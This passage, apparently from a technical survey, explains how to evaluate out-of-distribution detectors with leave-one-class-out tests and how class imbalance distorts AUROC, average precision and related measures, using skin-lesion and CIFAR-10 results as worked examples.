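The results for fungi and spiders suggest that detection improves with accuracy, but Ahmed and Courville warn against relying on this. When they covered a random 16 × 16 patch near the centre of each 32 × 32 pixel CIFAR-10 image, mean accuracy rose from 96.03% to 96.27%, while mean average precision fell from 34.9% to 34.4%. They think masking may improve the classifier's accuracy while causing it to learn less about whole objects. The fall in precision is smaller than the spread over seeds (±0.7), so it is weak evidence that masking harms detection, but the experiment does show that accuracy can rise without detection improving.

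Mulder and colleagues found a strong link between classification performance and detection performance in their brain recordings. On their largest dataset, with 62 people, the rank correlation between the two was 0.77 for a score based on the softmax probabilities. This is compatible with the CIFAR-10 results. Some people's brain signals are much harder to classify than others', and a classifier that can barely separate the known movements has little chance of detecting a new one. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were all about 96% accurate, so differences in accuracy can explain little of why deer are easier to detect than automobiles.

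Mulder and colleagues also had equal numbers of recordings for each movement, and they found that detection differed by held-out class in two of their three datasets. In the largest, rest and moving both hands were easier to detect than moving the left or right hand alone. In another, rest was easier than the left hand overall, but the pattern depended on the detector. Hand movements scored higher with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with random neurons switched off and measures the uncertainty of the averaged prediction. They scored lower with a detector that models the density of the known features. Mulder and colleagues warn that a high average over easily detected classes can hide failures on the others.

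The result can still depend on which classes are held out when several are held out together. *Beyond the Class Subspace* withheld about a third of the classes in each of eight datasets and repeated this with five different splits. With MSP and an ordinary classifier, the average AUROC was 74% for clothing pictures, with a spread of ±17 points over the splits, and 85% ± 12 for colon tissue slides. Each split withheld three classes in both datasets. The spread was only ±1 for food photographs, where each split withheld 34 of 101 classes, so a few unusual classes could not dominate the result. But it was only ±3 for rocks, with two of seven classes withheld, so the number of classes isn't the only thing that affects the spread.

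### The hard classes change with the detector

If some classes were always hard, an experimenter could save time by testing only on those. In *Deep Anomaly Detection by Residual Adaptation*, Deecke, Ruff and colleagues (2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 and STL-10 tests with a very different detector. They froze the weights of a network pretrained on ImageNet and added small trainable layers that learned to separate the known classes from a large set of outliers.

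On CIFAR-10, the mean average precision was 72.7%, compared with 41.6% for the best method in Ahmed and Courville's tests. The score for automobiles rose from 17.4% to 88.4%, making one of the hardest classes one of the easiest. The score for airplanes fell from 49.8% to 42.9%, making them the hardest class. On STL-10, the order of difficulty was largely reversed, with a rank correlation of −0.75 between the two sets of results. Ships went from the hardest class to the easiest, and birds from the easiest to the second hardest.

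The outliers probably explain some of this. For CIFAR-10, Deecke and colleagues used CIFAR-100 as the outliers, which includes pickup trucks and buses but no airplanes. Training on those images would teach the detector to reject road vehicles in general, including cars it had never seen. Pretraining is a less convincing explanation, because ImageNet contains both cars and airliners. Whatever the cause, a class's difficulty depends partly on the detector, so one detector's hardest class can't serve as a standard test for other detectors.

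### Eight diseases of very different sizes

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Skin Lesion Images with Deep Isolation Forest* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2020) held out each of eight skin diseases in turn from a set of 25,331 images. The paper calls the dataset HAM10000, but those image and class counts are from ISIC 2019. HAM10000 has 10,015 images in seven classes, according to *Siamese Neural Networks for Skin Cancer Classification and New Class Detection* (Battle, Atapour-Abarghouei and McGough, 2022).

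Li and colleagues trained a classifier on 90% of the images of the seven known diseases and used the other 10% as the known test examples. They compared several detectors:

- Their own method fits an isolation forest to the features of each known disease. An isolation forest is a collection of decision trees that split the data at random, and it treats an input as unusual if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest.
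- The confidence method adds a branch to the network that learns to predict how sure the classifier should be.
- The Mahalanobis method takes the Mahalanobis distance from an input's features to the nearest class average.

The table gives the AUROC for each held-out disease, along with the number of images of that disease in ISIC 2019.

| Held-out disease | Images | Isolation forest | Confidence | Mahalanobis |
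|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moles (nevi) | 12,875 | 0.631 | 0.438 | 0.554 |
| Melanoma | 4,522 | 0.692 | 0.625 | 0.611 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 3,323 | 0.754 | 0.824 | 0.570 |
| Benign keratosis | 2,624 | 0.699 | 0.738 | 0.613 |
| Actinic keratosis | 867 | 0.694 | 0.791 | 0.551 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 628 | 0.761 | 0.832 | 0.576 |
| Vascular lesions | 253 | 0.748 | 0.481 | 0.599 |
| Dermatofibroma | 239 | 0.746 | 0.697 | 0.544 |

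None of these detectors is good enough for a clinic. At the threshold that accepted 95% of known images, the isolation forest also accepted 73% of basal cell carcinomas and 91% of moles when those classes were held out.

Of the two best detectors, the isolation forest did better when any of four diseases was held out, and the confidence method did better for the other four. The isolation forest leads by 0.037 on average, but the standard error of that lead, calculated from the eight differences, is 0.047. Without moles and vascular lesions, the confidence method would lead by 0.027.

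Comparing detectors on a single fold is therefore risky. Battle and colleagues held out only vascular lesions in their ISIC 2019 and HAM10000 tests, partly because these lesions are not cancerous. This can show that a method works, but in Li and colleagues' results, the isolation forest leads by 0.27 on vascular lesions, the largest gap for any disease.

Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues (2025) also argue in *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* that results on one dataset can vary greatly depending on how researchers split it. Their procedure divides the known examples into folds with the same class proportions, and divides the unseen examples by whole classes. To check it, they first compared detectors across many scenarios to establish which differences were statistically significant, then tested whether the procedure found the same ones. It scored up to 9.86 on a scale where 10 means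 perfect agreement. This suggests that researchers can often compare detectors reliably with a modest number of well-chosen folds, though 9.86 was the best score.

### Each fold trains a different classifier

In a balanced dataset, every fold removes the same amount of data, but in ISIC 2019, holding out moles removes 51% of the images, while holding out dermatofibromas removes less than 1%. The choice of held-out class can also change the imbalance among the remaining classes. With all eight diseases, the largest class is 54 times the size of the smallest (12,875 / 239). Without moles, melanoma becomes the largest class and the ratio falls to 19 (4,522 / 239). Without dermatofibromas, vascular lesions become the smallest class and the ratio falls only to 51. Holding out melanoma leaves the ratio at 54 but increases the moles' share of the known images from 51% to 62%.

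Moles may have the lowest AUROC because they resemble melanomas, and also because the classifier in that fold has only half as much training data, which might give it weaker features. The milder imbalance in that fold could instead raise the AUROC, because detectors tend to mistake rare known classes for unseen ones. The results can't separate these effects.

One way to separate these effects is to make the folds more alike. The experimenter could retrain the dermatofibroma fold on a random half of its known images. If AUROC barely changes, the amount of data probably doesn't explain the poor result for moles. A second run could reduce only the moles, to 4,522 images, which would bring the imbalance ratio to 18 (4,522 / 253), close to that of the fold without moles. Neither run would remove the effect of resemblance, since any fold that keeps moles has a different set of known diseases from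 the fold without them.

Eight diseases are too few to establish a relation between AUROC and the size of the held-out class. Larger held-out classes tend to have lower AUROC with the isolation forest, where the rank correlation is −0.60. For the confidence method it is −0.24. With only eight classes, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level.

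### How much of the difference is chance?

A rare class gives a fold few held-out images to test on, so its AUROC may be high or low by luck. In 1982 James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a formula that estimates this uncertainty. If A is the AUROC, m the number of held-out examples and n the number of known examples, the standard error is

SE = √{ [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn) },

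where Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A).

The AUROC is an average over all m × n pairs of held-out and known examples. These pairs are not independent, because each example appears in many of them, and Q₁ and Q₂ account for this dependence. Q₁ estimates the chance that two random held-out examples both outrank the same known example, and Q₂ estimates the chance that one held-out example outranks two known ones.

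With A = 0.80, Q₁ is 0.667 and Q₂ is 0.711. The standard errors for a test with 1,000 known examples are:

| Held-out examples | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.060 | 0.68–0.92 |
| 50 | 0.038 | 0.73–0.87 |
| 100 | 0.027 | 0.75–0.85 |
| 500 | 0.013 | 0.77–0.83 |

When the held-out class is small, adding known examples barely reduces the standard error. With 20 held-out examples, increasing the known examples from 1,000 to 10,000 only reduces it from 0.0599 to 0.0597. Measuring a rare class more precisely requires finding more images of it, or at least testing on all the available ones.

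Li and colleagues do not give standard errors or state how many held-out images each test used. The area under the precision-recall curve is close to 0.5 for the weakest detectors in every fold, which suggests equal numbers of known and held-out images. If the dermatofibroma test had 239 of each, the isolation forest's AUROC of 0.746 would have a standard error of about 0.022. Its scores for dermatofibroma (0.746) and vascular lesions (0.748) are therefore indistinguishable. The 0.06 gap between moles and melanoma is probably too large to be sampling error, because both classes have many images.

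Hanley and McNeil's formula applies to one trained classifier and assumes independent examples. Ten photographs from one patient contain less information than ten from different patients, so the real uncertainty is larger than the formula estimates when patients contribute several images. A bootstrap is better in that case. It repeatedly draws patients at random with replacement and recalculates the AUROC each time.

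The formula also leaves out the effect of retraining with another seed. The spread over seeds measures that effect, but it can't replace the standard error. In Ahmed and Courville's spider test, all three classifiers for *Argiope aurantia* were tested on the same 50 photographs of it. Their results differed by only ±0.4 points, but another 50 photographs might have given a noticeably different score.

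### Averaging the folds

The simplest summary is a plain mean, which gives every held-out class the same weight. An alternative is to weight each fold by the size of its held-out class. For Li and colleagues' detectors, the two summaries give quite different results:

| Detector | Plain mean | Mean weighted by class size | Lowest fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.716 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
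| Confidence | 0.678 | 0.578 | 0.438 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.577 | 0.573 | 0.544 |

(Li and colleagues give 0.714 as the isolation forest's mean, slightly below the average of their eight results.)

The confidence method is well ahead of the Mahalanobis method on the plain mean but almost level with it on the weighted mean, because moles have 51% of the weight. The weighted mean estimates how well a detector does if the new class is like the disease in a randomly chosen image, which is usually a mole. A disease missing from a training set is more likely to be rare than to be the most common one in the clinic, so the plain mean is usually the better summary.

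Large folds are measured more precisely, which is a reason to give them more weight, but a plain mean is fairly robust to one noisy fold. With eight folds, one fold's standard error of 0.060 adds at most 0.0075 to the standard error of the mean. The bigger uncertainty is usually how the detector would do on a ninth disease, and the variation between folds gives a rough idea of that. The standard deviation over the eight diseases is 0.045 for the isolation forest and 0.152 for the confidence method, so the confidence method's performance on a new disease is much harder to predict, even though it does best on half the folds.

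A third approach is to pool the scores from all the folds and calculate a single AUROC. This can be badly misleading, because each fold has its own classifier and a score of 0.3 may be high for one and low for another. Suppose that in one fold the known examples score 0.1 and the held-out ones 0.2, while in another the known examples score 0.5 and the held-out ones 0.6. Each detector separates its own examples perfectly, but if the folds are the same size, the pooled AUROC is only 0.75, because the held-out examples of the first fold rank below the known examples of the second.

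Pooling can also make useless detectors look good. Suppose one fold has 900 known examples and 100 held-out ones, another has 100 known and 900 held-out, and each detector scores at random within its fold. If every score in the second fold is higher than every score in the first, the pooled AUROC is 0.90, because most held-out examples are in the high-scoring fold and most known ones are in the low-scoring fold. The ranking then reflects which classifier produced the score. Something similar could happen with ISIC 2019 if the fold that holds out moles, which has by far the most held-out images, also had the least confident classifier.

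Fomin reported both pooled and per-dataset results for malicious-prompt classifiers. Pooling is useful there because AUC can't be calculated on a held-out dataset whose prompts are all malicious or all benign. In a leave-one-class-out test, every fold has both known and held-out examples, so each fold can have its own AUROC. If a pooled figure is still needed, the experimenter can first replace each score with its percentile among known validation examples from the same fold. In every fold, a score at the 95th percentile then means that the input looks less familiar than 95% of those examples.

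## How does class imbalance distort AUROC and precision-recall scores?

In a leave-one-class-out test, the numbers of known and held-out examples can differ greatly, and so can the sizes of the known classes. The first imbalance changes average precision but not the expected AUROC. The second can affect both scores and can hide a detector's complete failure on a tail class.

### AUROC is a weighted average over the known classes

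AUROC is an average over all pairs of a held-out and a known example. Suppose a test set has n known examples, of which n_c belong to class c. Grouping the comparisons by the class of the known example gives

AUROC = Σ_c (n_c / n) × A_c,

where A_c is the AUROC for the held-out examples against class c alone. Each known class therefore counts in proportion to its share of the known test examples. The number of held-out examples does not appear in the formula, so changing it does not raise or lower the AUROC on average.

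Here is an example with three known classes:

| Known class | Test examples | Share | AUROC against this class | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 900 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| Middle | 90 | 9% | 0.80 | 0.072 |
| Tail | 10 | 1% | 0.55 | 0.0055 |

The contributions add up to an overall AUROC of 0.93, while the plain mean of the three classes' AUROCs is only 0.77. The detector can barely tell tail examples from held-out ones, but this has almost no effect on the overall AUROC. Separating them perfectly would raise it by less than 0.005, and ranking every tail example above every held-out one would lower it by less than 0.006.

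In ISIC 2019, a dataset of skin images, moles make up 51% of the known images when dermatofibroma is held out, and vascular lesions make up 1%. The AUROC for that fold therefore mostly measures how well the detector tells dermatofibromas from moles. The mixture of known diseases also changes from fold to fold, which can explain part of the difference between two folds' AUROCs. For example, melanoma makes up 18% of the known images when dermatofibroma is held out and 36% when moles are held out.

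CIFAR-10 has the same number of test images for every known class, so the overall AUROC equals the plain mean of the per-class AUROCs and these distortions do not matter. A method developed on balanced data can therefore score just as well on unbalanced data even if it fails on the rare classes.

### A 95% threshold can reject an entire class

FPR95 has the same weakness. Its threshold accepts 95% of known examples, or 950 of the 1,000 in the case above, so all ten tail examples could be among the 50 it rejects.

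Suppose the detector flags 27 head examples, 13 middle examples and all ten tail examples. Its false-alarm rate, meaning the share of known examples it flags, is 3% for the head class, 14% for the middle class and 100% for the tail class. The overall rate is 5%, but at the same threshold it would be 39% if the three classes were equally common.

When actinic keratosis is held out of the skin images, the three rarest remaining diseases (squamous cell carcinoma, vascular lesions and dermatofibroma) make up 4.6% of the known images. A detector could flag every image of these diseases as unseen and still meet the 95% requirement.

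Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021) found a milder version of this problem even with balanced classes, in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*. On CIFAR-10, a classifier's top logits tend to be larger for some classes than for others, so a single threshold gives the classes different false-alarm rates. When they simulated changes in the mixture of classes, the overall rate drifted from the intended 5%, by about one percentage point in their example. An increase of that size adds many false alarms when most inputs are known.

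Their remedy is a separate threshold for each predicted class, set so that 95% of the known validation examples with that prediction pass. This makes the false-alarm rates more even, but it is harder to apply to tail classes. Ten validation examples are too few to set a 95% threshold accurately, because each one is 10% of the sample. The threshold also depends on the predicted class, so if the classifier mistakes a dermatofibroma for a mole, the detector applies the mole threshold. And if tail examples score like unseen ones, accepting 95% of them means accepting many unseen examples with the same predicted class.

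### Precision depends on how common unseen examples are

If p is the prevalence, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = p × r / [p × r + (1 − p) × f].

Consider a detector that flags 80% of held-out examples and 5% of known ones. Its precision varies enormously with prevalence:

| Prevalence | Precision |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02 |
| 1% | 0.14 |
| 5% | 0.46 |
| 10% | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.94 |

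The detector separates the two groups equally well in every row. But at 5% prevalence there are 19 known examples for each unseen one, so even a low false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct alarms.

In a leave-one-class-out test, prevalence depends on the size of the held-out class. The table is for test sets containing all images of the held-out disease and a fifth of the other images. For each ISIC 2019 fold, it gives the average precision expected from random scores and the precision of the detector that flags 80% of held-out images and 5% of known ones.

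| Held-out disease | Chance average precision | Precision of the 80%/5% detector |
|---|---|---|
| Moles (nevi) | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Melanoma | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| Benign keratosis | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Actinic keratosis | 0.15 | 0.74 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| Vascular lesions | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Dermatofibroma | 0.05 | 0.43 |

A detector that guesses at random would have a precision-recall score of 0.84 when moles are the held-out class, and a good detector could easily score lower than that when dermatofibroma is held out. Averaging the folds does not solve the problem, because the random detector would still average 0.31, which depends only on the class sizes and the choice to test on a fifth of the known images.

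Published results show the same effect. In three of Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests, MSP had the same AUROC, 95%, but very different areas under the precision-recall curve (which average precision estimates). The area was 97% for the scenes in the CIFAR-10 test, where prevalence was 67%. It was only 60% for product reviews tested against film reviews and for the missing news subjects, where prevalence was 11% and 7% respectively. The shapes of the score distributions may explain some of the difference, but a reader who saw only the precision-recall figures might conclude that MSP worked much better on images than on text.

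### Does AUROC make detectors look too good?

Researchers disagree about whether AUROC suits unbalanced data. In *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021) say AUROC has the desirable property of being unaffected by class imbalance. The formula above supports this claim for imbalance between known and held-out examples, but not for imbalance among the known classes. The paper's main image tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose known classes are equal in size, so the distinction made no difference there.

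Ahmed and Courville see the same insensitivity as a fault. They did not report AUROC because known examples greatly outnumbered held-out ones in all their tests, and they said this imbalance would make the scores optimistic. Hendrycks and Gimpel had already warned that AUROC is not ideal when the two groups differ greatly in size. The argument is still common, and *What Information Matters?* (2026), a paper on detecting unfamiliar data in graphs (networks of linked items), repeats it while reporting both AUROC and precision-recall scores.

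*Learning Discriminative and Generalizable Anomaly Detector for Dynamic Graph with Limited Supervision* (2026) explains that AUROC uses the false-alarm rate (false alarms divided by known examples), which can be low despite many false alarms when there are very many known examples. For instance, with 100,000 known examples and 100 unseen ones, a false-alarm rate of 1% means 1,000 false alarms and at most 100 correct ones, so more than 90% of the alarms are false.

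It can therefore be too optimistic to interpret an AUROC of 0.95 as meaning that most alarms are correct. The imbalance has not inflated the AUROC itself, because the same detector would have the same expected AUROC with equal numbers of known and unseen examples.

Average precision avoids this misunderstanding only if the prevalence in the test resembles the prevalence in use. The 10% prevalence in Ahmed and Courville's CIFAR-10 tests is unrelated to how often users of a species-identification app photograph an undiscovered species. If new species make up one in a thousand photographs, average precision measured at 10% prevalence also makes the alarms look far more reliable than they are.

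Ahmed and Courville's criticism is stronger when a tail class scores higher than the held-out examples. Suppose a test has 1,000 known examples, ten of them from a tail class, and 50 held-out examples. The detector ranks the tail examples highest, then all the held-out examples, then the other known ones. The AUROC is 0.99, although the first ten alarms are all false. The average precision is 0.65, which reflects these errors much more clearly.

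Even so, average precision doesn't show which class the errors come from. It would also be 0.65 if the ten examples at the top of the list came from the head class, although losing ten examples is a minor fault in a class of 900 and a total failure in a class of ten. Average precision also depends on prevalence, so the same ten errors would give 0.95 with 1,000 held-out examples instead of 50.

### What average precision rewards

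The most detailed criticism of preferring precision-recall area comes from McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They wrote both measures in terms of the false-alarm rate. Set the threshold at the score of each held-out example in turn, let f be the false-alarm rate there, and let q be the share of all test examples flagged. Then

AUROC = 1 − average of f,

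AUPRC = 1 − (1 − p) × average of (f / q),

where AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve and both averages run over the held-out examples.

In the earlier example of eight skin images, the two dermatofibromas ranked first and fourth. No known image ranks above the first, so f is 0 there. At the fourth, the detector has flagged two of the six known images and half of all the images, so f is 1/3 and q is 1/2. The AUROC is 1 − (0 + 1/3)/2 = 0.83, and the AUPRC is 1 − 0.75 × (0 + 2/3)/2 = 0.75, the same values as before.

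Dividing by q gives false alarms near the top of the ranking more weight, because q is small there. McDermott and colleagues proved that correcting any mistake between neighbours in the ranking raises AUROC by the same amount, but raises AUPRC more if the mistake is near the top.

Suppose the two dermatofibromas instead rank second and eighth out of eight. The AUROC is 0.42 and the average precision is 0.375. Moving the higher one up a place raises the AUROC to 0.50 and the average precision to 0.625. Moving the lower one up instead also raises the AUROC to 0.50, but it raises the average precision only to 0.39.

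The choice between the two measures should depend on which mistakes matter, not just on whether the data are unbalanced. Average precision is useful when an expert has time to check only the ten most suspicious images, because mistakes near the top of the ranking then matter most. If missing a new disease would cause serious harm, the held-out images ranked near the bottom matter most, and McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC. They also recommend it for comparing models when nobody knows how people will use them.

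Ahmed and Courville assumed that unseen examples are rare and that detecting them matters more than avoiding false alarms. McDermott and colleagues would use AUROC in that situation, although Ahmed and Courville rejected it. They list Ahmed and Courville's paper among 424 that claim precision-recall area is better for unbalanced data, which they found partly by an automated search of more than 1.5 million papers. Of these 424 papers, 167 gave no source for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it. The paper most often cited in error argues that the precision-recall *curve* can be more informative, which does not imply that the area under it is a better way to choose a model.

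McDermott and colleagues also argue that AUPRC can be unfair to groups in which positives are rare. They simulated two equally large groups, one with 5% positives and the other with 1%, then repeatedly tried several small random reorderings of the scores and kept the best. Choosing by AUPRC lowered the AUROC within the 1% group, while choosing by overall AUROC raised it within both groups. In tests on four real datasets, evidence of the bias was mixed where the groups had similar shares of positives and clearer where the shares differed more.

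In OOD detection, the groups might be two hospitals, one of which sees more cases of a new disease. Choosing a detector by average precision could then favour the hospital with more cases. But McDermott and colleagues' proof assumes that scores in the group with few positives are accurate probabilities of being positive. Detection scores usually aren't, so the strength of the effect is unclear.

McDermott and colleagues' defence of AUROC also does not extend to known classes of different sizes. AUROC gives every pair of examples the same weight, so a class with 90% of the known examples gets 90% of the weight. They avoided this problem by using groups of equal size in their simulation and balancing the groups in the real datasets. Their results are a good argument against choosing average precision merely because unseen examples are rare, but they do not show that AUROC treats head and tail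 classes fairly.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents trained by trial and error, uses AUROC as its main threshold-free measure and precision-recall area as a secondary one, much as McDermott and colleagues recommend. It also reports false alarms at a chosen threshold and how quickly the detector raises an alarm, which neither area measures.

### Reporting each known class separately

The simplest remedy for imbalance among the known classes is to report A_c for each one. The skin data would have 8 × 7 = 56 such values, one for each pair of held-out and known diseases. They would show, for example, whether a low AUROC for moles comes mainly from confusion with melanomas. The unweighted mean of the seven values in each fold gives every known disease the same weight.

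A clinic can also use these values to calculate the AUROC for its own patients without running another test. If it sees proportionally more melanomas and fewer moles than the dataset contains, it can replace the weights n_c / n with its own proportions. This works as long as its images of each disease resemble those in the test.

The drawback of the plain mean is that it gives a noisy tail-class result as much weight as the head class's result. With 100 held-out examples and a tail class of ten, an AUROC of 0.55 has a standard error of about 0.09, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.37 to 0.73. The plain mean is still better than a precise average in which the tail class has almost no influence, but the number of tail examples should appear beside the result.

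The same approach works when several unseen classes appear in one test. Araújo, Aresta and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot out-of-distribution detection for automated screening in retinal OCT images*, trained a classifier to recognise healthy retinas and three forms of macular degeneration, then tested it on three other eye diseases, which had 162, 114 and 19 test images. To stop the larger groups from dominating, they drew 19 images of each disease at random, calculated the AUROC against images from the known classes, and averaged the results over 100 draws.

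Because AUROC is also an average over the held-out examples, this gives almost exactly the unweighted mean of the three AUROCs. Calculating that mean is simpler and avoids noise from the random draws. Araújo and colleagues balanced only the unseen diseases. The known classes remained unequal in size, with the most common making up 33% of the known images and the rarest 13%.

### Fixing the prevalence

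Average precision is easier to compare across folds if the experimenter samples each fold to have the same prevalence. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) used this method in a contest to detect early cancerous changes in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the lower gullet. The measurement problem is the same as in OOD detection, although these systems had seen such changes in training.

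Their test set had 23,176 normal images and 3,232 abnormal ones, a prevalence of 12%. In routine monitoring they expected about 100 normal images for each abnormal one. To match that ratio, they kept all the normal images and drew about 232 abnormal ones at random. They repeated this 1,000 times and reported the median of each measure, including the precision at the threshold that catches 90% of abnormal images.

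Precision depends heavily on prevalence. A system that catches 90% of abnormal images and flags 5% of normal ones would have 72% precision on the full test set, but only 15% at the expected prevalence. To reach 50% precision at that prevalence, it would have to flag no more than 0.9% of normal images. Jaspers and colleagues found that several of the 11 teams' systems separated normal from abnormal images well overall, but most had low precision.

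Weighting the examples achieves the same thing without discarding any. To set the prevalence to p, the experimenter gives the held-out examples a total weight of p and the known examples a total weight of 1 − p, then calculates precision with these weights. Dividing the known examples' weight equally among their classes also corrects for differences in class size.

Choosing p is harder because nobody knows how often a new class will appear, so it makes sense to report results at several values, such as 1%, 5% and 50%. At low prevalence, the result also depends on very few known images. In the fold that leaves out moles, a fifth of the images of other diseases comes to 2,491. At a prevalence of 1%, a detector that catches 80% of the moles would have a precision of only 50% if it also flagged 20 of those images.

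### Combining the two precision-recall areas

Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, had the opposite imbalance. Their three medical benchmarks contain far more unseen images than known ones, which makes precision look high when unseen images are the positives and low when known images are. They therefore calculated the area both ways and combined the two with the harmonic mean,

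H = 2 × AUPR_in × AUPR_out / (AUPR_in + AUPR_out),

where AUPR_in treats known examples as positives and AUPR_out treats unseen ones as positives. The harmonic mean is low if either area is low, so a high AUPR_out can't hide a poor AUPR_in.

The harmonic mean still depends on prevalence. Random scores give an AUPR_out of about p and an AUPR_in of about 1 − p, so their harmonic mean is 2p(1 − p). The table gives this value for an unseen dataset of average size in each benchmark.

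| Benchmark | Unseen images per known image | Chance AUPR_out | Chance AUPR_in | Chance harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides (MIDOG) | 24.3 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Gallbladder surgery (PhaKIR) | 59.4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Brain scans (OASIS-3) | 3.3 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.36 |

A harmonic mean of 36% would be worthless on the brain scans but far above chance on the surgery images. Averaged over the harder unseen datasets, MSP had an AUROC of 53% and a harmonic mean of 37%. The AUROC is clearly close to chance, but the harmonic mean is hard to interpret without knowing each dataset's chance level.

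Gutbrod and colleagues point out that clinics usually see many more known inputs than unseen ones, while their benchmarks contain more unseen inputs. Weighting the examples to match a realistic prevalence would address this mismatch directly. The harmonic mean of the two areas is more useful at a prevalence of 50%, where its chance value is 0.5, but the areas are also easy to read separately at that prevalence.

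### Measuring the gap between scores

*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) raised a different objection to AUROC, that a detector can have a perfect AUROC even if a tiny change in the threshold would cause many mistakes. The paper proposed the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). For scores between 0 and 1, AUTC is the average of the areas under two curves, which plot the false-alarm rate and the share of unseen examples missed against the threshold. A detector that gives every known example 0 and every unseen example 1 has an AUTC of 0, the best possible value.

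The area under the false-alarm curve equals the mean score of the known examples, and the area under the other curve equals 1 minus the mean score of the unseen ones. The measure therefore simplifies to

AUTC = (1 + mean known score − mean unseen score) / 2.

Under this formula, AUTC does not depend on the numbers of known and unseen examples, but the mean known score still weights each class by its share of the known examples. If 990 known examples score 0.1 and ten tail examples score 0.9, the mean is 0.108. The tail class's high scores change the AUTC by only 0.004.

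AUTC also depends on the scale of the scores. If every known example scores 0.1 and every unseen one 0.3, the AUTC is 0.40. Multiplying all the scores by three halves it to 0.20, although tripling the threshold as well would leave every decision unchanged. Distance and energy scores have no fixed upper limit, so their AUTC depends on how the experimenter rescales them to between 0 and 1. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity, and also note that AUTC gives false alarms and missed examples equal weight, even though one may be more harmful than the other.

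Their experiments show that AUTC and AUROC can rank detectors differently. They compared two detectors built on CIFAR-10 classifiers. ODIN adjusts the input and the softmax before taking the top probability, while SNGP changes the network so that it is less certain about inputs far from the training data. On Tiny ImageNet, ODIN had the better AUROC (99.1% against 97.4%), but SNGP had the better AUTC (26.4% against 33.6%, where lower is better). The difference may reflect how each method spreads its scores over the range more than which one makes better decisions.

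Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' advice about thresholds is more useful for unbalanced data. They recommend choosing one threshold without looking at the test's unseen examples, then reporting the resulting errors. At the threshold that flagged 5% of CIFAR-10 images, ODIN missed 4% of the Tiny ImageNet images but 51% of the house numbers. In a leave-one-class-out test, an evaluator can set each fold's threshold using validation examples from the known classes. Reporting every known class's false-alarm rate at that threshold would show whether the detector rejects a whole tail class, which AUTC and the overall AUROC are unlikely to show.

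## Why do detectors mistake rare known classes for unseen ones?

A classifier trained on unequal classes learns how common each class is as well as what it looks like, and it favours the common classes when an input is unclear. Detectors built on such a classifier tend to flag examples of rare classes as unseen and to accept examples of unseen classes as members of common ones.

### How class sizes affect the scores

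A classifier's softmax outputs estimate

P(y | x) = P(x | y) × P(y) / P(x),

where P(y) is the share of training examples in class y and P(x | y) is how likely that class is to produce the input x. Suppose 90% of the training images belong to a head class and 10% to a tail class. An unseen image fits both classes equally well, while a real tail image fits the tail class nine times better than the head class. Exact probabilities would be:

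| Image | Head and tail probabilities | MSP | MSP if the classes were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Tail class | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

When the known classes differ in size, maximum softmax probability (MSP) scores the unseen image higher than the tail image, so the detector accepts the unseen image as known and rejects the tail image as unseen. When the classes are equal in size, MSP scores the known image higher, as it should.

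A network also learns weaker features for tail classes because it sees few examples of them. *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) plots the features of a network trained on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10. Horses and ships, which had few training images, overlapped heavily with unseen images, while airplanes, automobiles and birds, which had many, were well separated from them. When the network was trained on the balanced dataset, the unseen images were well separated from every known class.

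This version of CIFAR-10 has since become a standard benchmark. It has an imbalance ratio of 100, with airplanes the largest class and trucks the smallest. The test set has equal numbers of every known class, so each counts equally in the AUROC. The unseen images come from six other datasets. *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) prepared the versions used because earlier OOD test sets contained many images of known classes.

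Wang and colleagues compared balanced and unbalanced training. Outlier exposure and NTOM both train on extra outliers, but NTOM has an additional output for outliers and selects the most informative ones to train on.

| Method | AUROC, balanced (%) | AUROC, unbalanced (%) | Accuracy, balanced (%) | Accuracy, unbalanced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.9 | 72.3 | 93.5 | 72.3 |
| Outlier exposure | 96.7 | 89.9 | 92.8 | 73.3 |
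| NTOM | 96.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 66.4 |

Imbalance may not explain the whole drop, because making CIFAR-10 unbalanced also removes about three quarters of its training images. *Detecting Out-of-distribution Data through In-distribution Class Prior* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by comparing balanced and unbalanced subsets of ImageNet with the same total number of images. All four detection scores tested, including MSP and the energy score, did worse after unbalanced training.

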